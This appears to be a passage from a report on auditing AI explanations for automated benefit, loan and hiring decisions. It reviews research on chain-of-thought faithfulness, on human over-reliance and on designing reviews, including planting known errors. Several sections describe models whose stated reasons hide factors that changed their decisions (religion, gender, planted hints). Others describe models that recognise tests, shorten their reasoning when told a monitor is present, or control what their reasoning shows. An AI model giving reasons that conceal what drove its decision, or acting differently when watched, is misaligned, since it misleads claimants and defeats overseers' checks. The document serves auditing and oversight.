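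In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found effects small enough that a 40-file audit could miss them. They tested seven models on simulated hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using up to 2,500 files for each fact they changed. Software proposed facts that might matter, wrote paired versions of each file and applied McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of facts tested. They called an influence unverbalized if the reasons cited the fact in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

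Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection cited debt that was too high for the applicant's income, and its explanation for the approval cited good credit that outweighed the same debt. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In a sample of 40 files, a 3.7-point difference would produce a net change of one or two decisions.

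In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. Three models favoured loan applicants whose English seemed more proficient, by two to five points. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these figures show what the test can detect but don't measure bias in current models.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a mention. Arcuschin and colleagues count dismissing a fact as "not a factor", but not simply repeating it from the file. Grok 4.1 Fast was rated the most transparent model partly because it often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. This rule is too generous for a reviewer's purposes. If the decision flips when nationality changes, an explanation that denies nationality mattered is worse than one that leaves it out, so an audit should count denials separately.

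Changing one fact cleanly is also difficult. A new name can suggest a different social class, and a file with a new nationality may still contain the old residence permit. A quality check by Arcuschin and colleagues rejected 42% of the facts their software had proposed, mostly because the altered files might also differ in some other way. Auditors also miss any influence that nobody thought to test.

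### Adding a cue that should not matter

A tester can add a cue that should not influence the decision, such as a caseworker's note reading "I expect this one is a refusal", instead of changing a fact about the claimant. The tester counts the decisions that change in the direction the cue suggests, then calculates the share of those in which the reasons acknowledge the cue.

In 2023 Turpin and others introduced a test of whether a model's chain of thought mentions a cue that influences its answer. They suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question, or showed the model sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue. In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, with cues such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.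 When the cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

The newer designs deal better with randomness. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs each question up to 500 times without a hint and 500 times with one, such as "My friend thinks the answer is (X)." Across the questions, how often the model picks the hinted option without the hint ranges from almost never to almost always. This matters because a hint can do little to increase how often the model gives an answer it already favours. In a benefits office, if a file leads to refusal in 40% of runs without the caseworker's note and 60% with it, the note raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, which a single pair of runs could not show.

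Under the instructions in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a complete derivation that happens to end at the suggested answer does not count as acknowledging the cue, but choosing (C) because "it seems to be the expected answer" does, since it shows awareness that somebody suggested an answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a cue may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, since any short text omits some of what influenced a model. On three small models, they first reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of the explanations for swayed answers not mentioning the cue. They then sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention it. For a professor's hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts on one model but stayed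 below 50% on the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for hints in metadata or visual marks.

A missing mention does not make the rest of an explanation false. But a model that mentions the cue only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a claimant gets only one letter. If the caseworker's note changed the decision, a letter that omits it leads the claimant to dispute the wrong thing, and it makes little difference to them whether the letter is called unfaithful or incomplete.

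Cue tests also become less informative as models improve. A model that no longer follows stray hints gives no swayed answers to count, and its resistance to hints doesn't show whether the reasons it gives are faithful about other influences on its answers.

### Predicting other decisions from the explanation

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help somebody predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test that still works on models that ignore hints. A second model sees a case, the first model's answer and a similar case. It predicts the answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

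(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. All the pairs came from real data, and except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%.

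Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. For GPT-5.2, it was 7.7%. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

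Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information available only to the model that wrote them. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores dropped slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The difference is too consistent to be chance, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. But explanations from unrelated models, which had no access to the original model's workings, provided almost nine tenths of the benefit. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reports what determined the decision.

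The scores are averages, so they are weak evidence about any single refusal. Randomness also lowers them, because a model that can answer the same question differently each time can't be fully predicted. Even a predictor that always picked Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%.

### Measuring the effect of every concept

The nationality audit examines one fact. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, extend the idea to every concept in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's age. For each concept they estimate two quantities:

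- its effect, meaning how much the model's answers change when another model rewrites the question with that concept altered or removed
- its mention rate, meaning how often the explanations present it as a reason

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite that concept. It is close to 1 if the concepts with large effects are also the ones the explanations cite.

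They measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the answer probabilities before and after the change:

effect = Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) ÷ p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is its probability after the change. When a concept can change in several ways, the effect is the average over those changes.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job. It prefers candidate B, a woman, in 74% of 100 runs. After the researchers swap the candidates' genders and nothing else, it prefers candidate A, now the woman, in 70% of runs. The effect of gender is therefore

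0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The mention rate is zero. The explanations cite skills, personality and age, and never gender.

Matton and colleagues ran the full method on 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 answers to each version:

| Model | Score on social questions | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
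| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty is too large to rank these models, which are old anyway. GPT-4o's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

The results for individual concepts are more useful. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of only 0.07, so a doctor using the explanations to check the answer would have looked at the wrong evidence.

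A single score can also hide the most important omission. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social questions, yet its explanations left out social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o scored lower mainly because of a less harmful omission. It often declined to choose between two people because the question mentioned their wealth or another social trait, but its explanations cited only the lack of evidence. An auditor should read the table of concepts before the score.

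Overlapping concepts cause the same problem here as duplicated evidence does in the comprehensiveness test. If a file gives both nationality and place of birth, each could appear to have no effect.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

If the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, a tester can alter that text and see whether the verdict changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

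- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer was already settled, the remaining sentences did not produce it.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. An unchanged answer suggests that the model was ignoring its own text.
- They had another model reword the reasoning. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information a reader could not see.
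- They replaced the reasoning with dots. If accuracy stayed high, the model would be using the extra computing time and not the words.

Rewording made almost no difference and dots did not improve accuracy, so neither of the last two worries was supported in that model. Results of the first two tests varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Reasoning can also determine an answer without making it much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning, although it improved accuracy by only about one point.

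Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, changed its answer less often after reasoning than a model with 13 billion did. A more capable model can more often reach the same answer without writing out its reasoning.

Recent disclosures are consistent with this. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought than an earlier model could, and that its reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits, by contrast, find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, though they still find some. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so a benefits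 office cannot simply look up how its supplier's model would perform.

In the warehouse worker's case, a tester could change "recovery in eight weeks" to "recovery in eighteen months" in the model's working and have the model continue from there. If it still refuses the claim because the injury will not last twelve months, the sentence may not have determined the verdict, or the model may have corrected the figure using the one in the file. Correcting the error is good behaviour, but the verdict is the same in both cases, so the tester has to read what the model wrote after the change to tell them apart.

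Even when the verdict depends on the reasoning, an unmentioned factor may have shaped that reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) tests for this influence by restarting the reasoning from different points, which can show whether an unmentioned hint alters the argument early, in the framing of the question, or later, in the weighing of the evidence.

Tests of this kind often give different results from cue tests. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that did not mention a cue and replaced them with dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had contributed to the answer. They conclude that such reasoning can be faithful. But a misleading text that helped produce the decision would give the same result.

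### Looking inside the model

All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. A tester who has the model's files can also measure its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a case. In the experiments described earlier, researchers used such measurements to predict a model's answer before it had written its reasons.

A second use is to look for a characteristic that the reasons never mention. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studied hiring decisions by models that inferred race or gender from clues such as the applicant's college. The resulting bias did not appear in the chain of thought. The researchers used simple artificial examples to find patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised those patterns while the models made their decisions. Bias fell to under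 1% in most tests and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models still performed well.

An auditor could do the same with nationality. If neutralising the pattern turns a refusal into an award, the model's internal representation of nationality probably contributed to the refusal, even if nobody could write a version of the file that changed only nationality. The main doubt is whether the pattern represents only nationality. It might also encode how fluent the claimant's letter is, in which case neutralising it would remove both.

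### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this type do not measure faithfulness. Changing a file, adding a cue or corrupting the reasoning only shows whether a model's outputs agree with one another. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes whose outputs happen to match. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results, which would be strange if they all measured the same property.

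Their own alternative, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to measure how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. If the model refused the worker's claim mainly because of the doctor's note but wrote its explanation mainly from the employer's letter, the two sets of values will differ. They accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures only consistency.

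The objection is correct that good test results do not prove an office's explanations are faithful, because consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. The objection is much weaker when a model fails. If changing only the claimant's nationality reliably reverses the decision, then nationality affected the outcome, whatever happened inside the model, and reasons that omit it leave out a cause of the decision. That is usually what a tribunal needs to know. The objection matters more for the prediction test, where a model can score well by giving reasons that merely fit its behaviour.

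*Position* (2026) accepts the description and proposes training models to be more consistent. Its method creates a new version of the case, changing the factors that the model cited as decisive in its chain of thought, and rewards the model if its decision changes as the reasoning implied. This might well produce better explanations. But once a developer has trained a model on a test, passing that test is weaker evidence, so an auditor should use a different one.

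### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested than when it is deciding a real claim. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of such awareness in their experiments. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports OpenAI's finding that telling GPT-6 Astra a monitor is present can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the model reasoning about how it will be graded, and warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

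Some models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better at this than its predecessors and Claude Mythos 5.1 is slightly better than its own, but that Gemini 4 Argon shows no improvement once they account for the length of the reasoning. They point out that a model that can disguise its reasoning might not do so.

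An auditor can make the model less likely to suspect a test by using real files with minimal changes, sending them through the normal system among ordinary claims, and leaving any mention of an audit out of the instructions. An invented claimant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, a combination that appeared in one of the loan files used by Arcuschin and colleagues, is more likely to look like a test. The auditor should also compare the results with the office's past decisions, which the model made before anyone was testing it. Awareness of a test mostly undermines reassuring results, because concealing the influence of nationality is a fault even if the model suspected a test.

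### True reasons that give bad advice

An explanation can pass every accuracy check and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing. The family's assets are above the limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars it from the programme. A language model correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

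The study covers 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and computer access control. Ordinary software applies the rules, and the model only explains the refusal. An explanation passes if changing some of the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. It must therefore cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Citing a single reason in full is enough only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven sets of rules, one correct reason was almost never enough when several applied.

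These are the pass rates for refusals sampled because they had more than one reason:

| Models | Share of explanations that pass |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

The commercial models did worse on complicated cases, averaging 84% on those with four or more independent reasons. The test cases are combinations of facts drawn at random from the rules, so these figures do not show how many real applicants would get bad advice.

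Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not help to find the failures. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have led to another refusal if the person had followed them. Asking language models to judge whether the reasons were correct did not help much either. They gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, and those marks barely distinguished advice that could work from advice that could not. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna distinguished the two very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but a weaker judge reached only 0.67.

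Asking for an explanation that tells people exactly what to change made almost no difference in the three models tested with that instruction. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rate of weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving three small models the complete list of reasons, calculated by the rule software, brought their average pass rate to 95%.

A letter can pass this test if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if the letter doesn't recommend that change. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, their specific advice would have reversed the decision in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Some refusals rest on facts that nobody can change, and the letter should say so when they do. An office that owns the rules can check each letter before sending it by making the recommended changes in a copy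 of the file and running the decision again.

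## Whether explanations help reviewers find wrong decisions

A reviewer with a faithful explanation still has to notice when the decision is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation that only makes reviewers trust the system more will increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance. Overall accuracy can then rise even though reviewers accept more wrong decisions.

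Suppose software makes 200 benefit decisions, of which 40 are wrong, and officials review all of them. These figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Right decisions overturned | 16 of 160 | 5 of 160 |
| Correct outcomes | 20 + 144 = 164 (82%) | 12 + 155 = 167 (83.5%) |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 30% |

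An office that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, although they left eight more people with a wrong decision. A high accuracy score is also easy to get here, because officials who approved every decision without reading it would score 80%.

### Explanations of wrong answers

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples on which the software was about as accurate as unaided people (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions). Some participants saw only the software's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews this was usually a set of highlighted words, and for logic questions a short written argument.

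Adding explanations to the software's answer and confidence made no significant difference to people's accuracy on any of the three tasks, which used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the software's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations helped even when the software was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

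The logic questions are the closest match to a refusal letter written by a language model. The researchers prepared a supporting argument for every option in the same concise style, so the arguments for wrong answers read as well as those for right ones.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. They showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with the model's verdict, which was wrong half the time. People chose whether to accept the verdict or do more research, and could click to open the two documents it was based on. Those who saw written reasons for the verdict accepted wrong verdicts 39% of the time, compared with 36% for those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, and 32% for those who read about the causes of the model's uncertainty. None of these differences was statistically significant.

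People read less when they were given written reasons. Without reasons, 83% opened both documents for every claim, but with them only 55% to 57% did. Reading less apparently did little harm when there were two short documents and half the verdicts were wrong. It could do more harm in a benefits office, where the document an official skips may be the only one that contradicts the decision.

### Making people think first

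Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if the design makes them think before they see it. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. Simulated software was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

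| | No software | Explanation shown at once | Made to answer, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the software when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The two groups with software were almost equally accurate overall, but when the software was wrong, one group found the right answer more than three times as often as the other. These real results follow the same pattern as the invented figures above. Even the better group did much worse on the questions the software got wrong than people who had no software.

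The experiment is weaker evidence for any one of the three designs than for the three together, because the figures pool them and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. It also doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because no group saw suggestions without them. The gains in choosing the best replacement went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, and an office can't assume that all its staff do, particularly late in the day.

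### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Reading an explanation carefully takes effort, and people may reasonably skip it if reading it doesn't save them effort overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Software named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

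The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where solving them unaided is slow, but not in small and medium ones. The same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following the words was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

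*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies, including the maze study. In the five where the explanation made the answer checkable, people and software together did better than either alone, but in 21 others they did not. In the remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, they did so even without explanations.

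That is a strong pattern, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations as checkable or not after the results were known. Other evidence fits the pattern less well. Warren and colleagues gave everyone easy access to the documents, and written reasons still made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts. They also cite earlier work in which listing sources was associated with lower over-reliance, but people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so most of that benefit can't have come from checking.

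Reviewers can sometimes use an explanation to confirm an answer but not to rule it out. If the explanation for a maze's exit gives a path that goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the exit may still be right. In the warehouse worker's disability claim, an official can confirm from a quotation of the March doctor's note that the doctor predicted recovery in eight weeks, but cannot learn from it that a June scan shows disc damage. Nobody can check on the day a loan is refused whether the applicant would have repaid it.

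Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than checkability when someone is making a single decision. I agree in the case of an official who can decide the claim again, because a pointer to the right document helps even if the software didn't rely on it. But the argument doesn't hold for a court that must decide whether a lender's actual grounds were lawful. Fok and Weld limit their claim to people making decisions with software's advice, and say that explanations may be more useful for audits.

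### Law students and judges

The best recent experiment with legal files concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant never responds to a claim. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt-collection request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which judgment was granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

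They built a tool that makes its recommendations easy to check. A language model extracts passages from the file, ordinary software confirms that each passage really appears there, and the model then writes a recommendation that cites the confirmed passages. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed real files with or without the tool. With it, they were right about 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and took about a quarter less time. Converting the published rates back into counts gives the defects they caught:

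| What the defect should have led to | Defects | Caught unaided | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| An amended claim | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The only large gain was on judgments that awarded too much money. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which matter less to a debtor than missed defects. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students got right. Because no group saw recommendations without the quoted passages, the experiment can't show how much the passages helped. The scoring may also have favoured the faster group, since any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes counted as satisfied.

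The unaided students caught eight of the 11 most serious defects, whereas the court had approved all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects of this kind. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Giving court staff the same checklist and time might help more than the tool did, although nobody has tested this.

Most of the evidence about judges concerns scores, not explanations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure does not measure whether they departed from the recommendations in the right cases. Another study covered 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed better at picking out relevant facts from additional information. Weaker judges were more likely to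 jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct.

### Choosing reasons to fit the decision

A decision-maker can also defend a decision by choosing which true facts to present. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2022) shows how easy this is, using records of Florida defendants whom COMPAS had rated as high or low risk. In the study, the decision-maker could defend a rating only with one kind of statement, such as "defendants charged with a felony who have two earlier convictions reoffended significantly more often than defendants in general". Each statement could use one or two of six items about the charge and the person's criminal record, and none could mention race, sex or age.

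Six items give six single statements and 15 pairs, so there are 21 possible statements about each defendant. Software can test them all against past cases and show the defendant one that supports the rating. The defendant can confirm that it is true but never sees the ones that point the other way. Zhou and Joachims tried this on 1,235 defendants with four ways of rating them:

| Basis of the rating | Ratings that a true statement could defend |
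|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91% |
| Race alone | 88% |
| Perfect knowledge of who reoffended | 92% |
| Chance | 83% |

For 68% of defendants, a true statement was available for either rating. The method even worked for most ratings based on race alone, although the statements never mentioned race.

These statements describe past defendants, not the model, so they are justifications in this report's sense, not explanations. A tester could identify many of them by changing the cited fact and running the model again, but a defendant who has only a single letter can't do that.

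Comparing many letters is of limited help in identifying a dishonest system. Zhou and Joachims used statements with up to three items each and checked how often other people who fitted a statement had received the rating it was used to defend. The rate was 67% for COMPAS and 62% for the ratings based on race, and no obvious threshold separates an honest system from a dishonest one. When they let the statements mention race, the rate for the race-based ratings rose to 92%, while the others rose by less than two points. An auditor can run this comparison from case data and outcomes without reading the official explanations, so a regulator that has to choose between the data and the letters should ask for the data first.

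The office should set its method of choosing reasons for individual refusals before it decides any cases, and record every reason the method produces.

### What makes a review real

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee expects reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

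The committee's recommendations are not law, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government let its deadline for replying pass without making any commitments. But UK data protection law already asks whether a human was meaningfully involved, and these four conditions are a practical way to answer. An office could look for the following:

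| Condition | Evidence that it exists | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer opened the whole file and the recorded grounds | The reviewer saw a score and a summary |
| Independence | The reviewer recorded a view before seeing the software's | Only disagreement needs written reasons |
| Authority | The reviewer can change the outcome | A manager must approve each change |
| Time | Logged time is realistic for the length of the file | Four minutes for 55 pages, or under five seconds a page |

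Independence is the easiest to undermine by accident. Nevada plans to investigate whenever a referee departs from the software's draft. This may be meant as quality control, but it makes it safer for referees to agree with the draft. Investigating a random sample of agreements as well would reduce the pressure to agree.

A written policy is weak evidence that any of this happens. Green, cited by Crick, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that they often rely on people to do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably. Uber says its policies included human review, but it would need records to show what the reviewers actually did.

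The rate at which reviewers overturn decisions is poor evidence too. In the invented example at the start of this section, officials overturned 18% of decisions without explanations and 8.5% with them. Neither figure shows how many wrong decisions they missed.

### What to show first and what to link

The experiments support a particular order of work for contested refusals:

1. The official sees the file and the questions to answer, but not the software's findings, and records a provisional answer to each question.
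2. The software's findings appear, each linked to the exact passage it cites.
3. The official makes a final decision and gives a reason, whether or not they agree with the software.

In the warehouse worker's case, the official could read the June scan before learning that the software had relied on the March note. The evidence for this order comes partly from studies of people looking at photographs of meals. An office without enough staff to follow this order in every case could use it for close cases and a random sample of the rest.

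The display should show the strongest passage against the decision next to each cited passage, and list the documents that the software did not cite. Otherwise the links lead the official only to evidence that supports the decision. Showing both sides is reasonable, but its benefit is unproven. Bansal and colleagues found that people agreed less with uncertain answers when they saw arguments for both options, but did not become significantly more accurate.

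The display can also mark faults that ordinary software can detect. The blue path in the maze required only the rule that a path can't cross a wall, not knowledge of the right exit. In a benefits office, software could flag a quotation that is not in the file, a date outside the qualifying period or a sum that does not add up. Written reasons should come last, after the official has opened the evidence.

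### Planting known errors

An office can't work out from its ordinary cases what share of errors its reviewers catch, because it doesn't know which decisions were wrong. It can find out by planting some that are. Buçinca and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues both controlled exactly which answers the software got wrong, and an office can do much the same:

1. Take closed cases in which the right outcome is settled, and change the names.
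2. Give some of them a wrong decision with a fluent explanation, and leave others correct.
3. Put them in the normal queue, but block any letter or payment.
4. Count how many wrong decisions the reviewers overturn, and how many right ones.

The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, without saying which cases contain them. The planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers probably look harder when mistakes are common. In the online experiments with reviews, logic questions, factual claims, meals and mazes, the software was wrong 16% to 50% of the time. If 50 reviewers each receive one planted error a week among 40 ordinary cases, the office will have 100 results in two weeks.

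A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If an office catches 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of the errors that remain. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and correctly overturn 30 real decisions in the same period:

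30 ÷ 0.60 = 50 wrong decisions, of which 20 got through

The office can test explanations in the same way, by showing them to a random half of its reviewers. It would need roughly 90 planted errors in each half to have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of errors caught. It would need more if reviewers differ a lot in skill.

All these calculations assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Arithmetic slips are easy to plant but also easy to catch, so an office that tested its reviewers with them would overestimate how well those reviewers find real errors. Decisions that a tribunal has overturned are a better source of test cases because they contain real errors that at least one reviewer missed, although they leave out errors that nobody has noticed.
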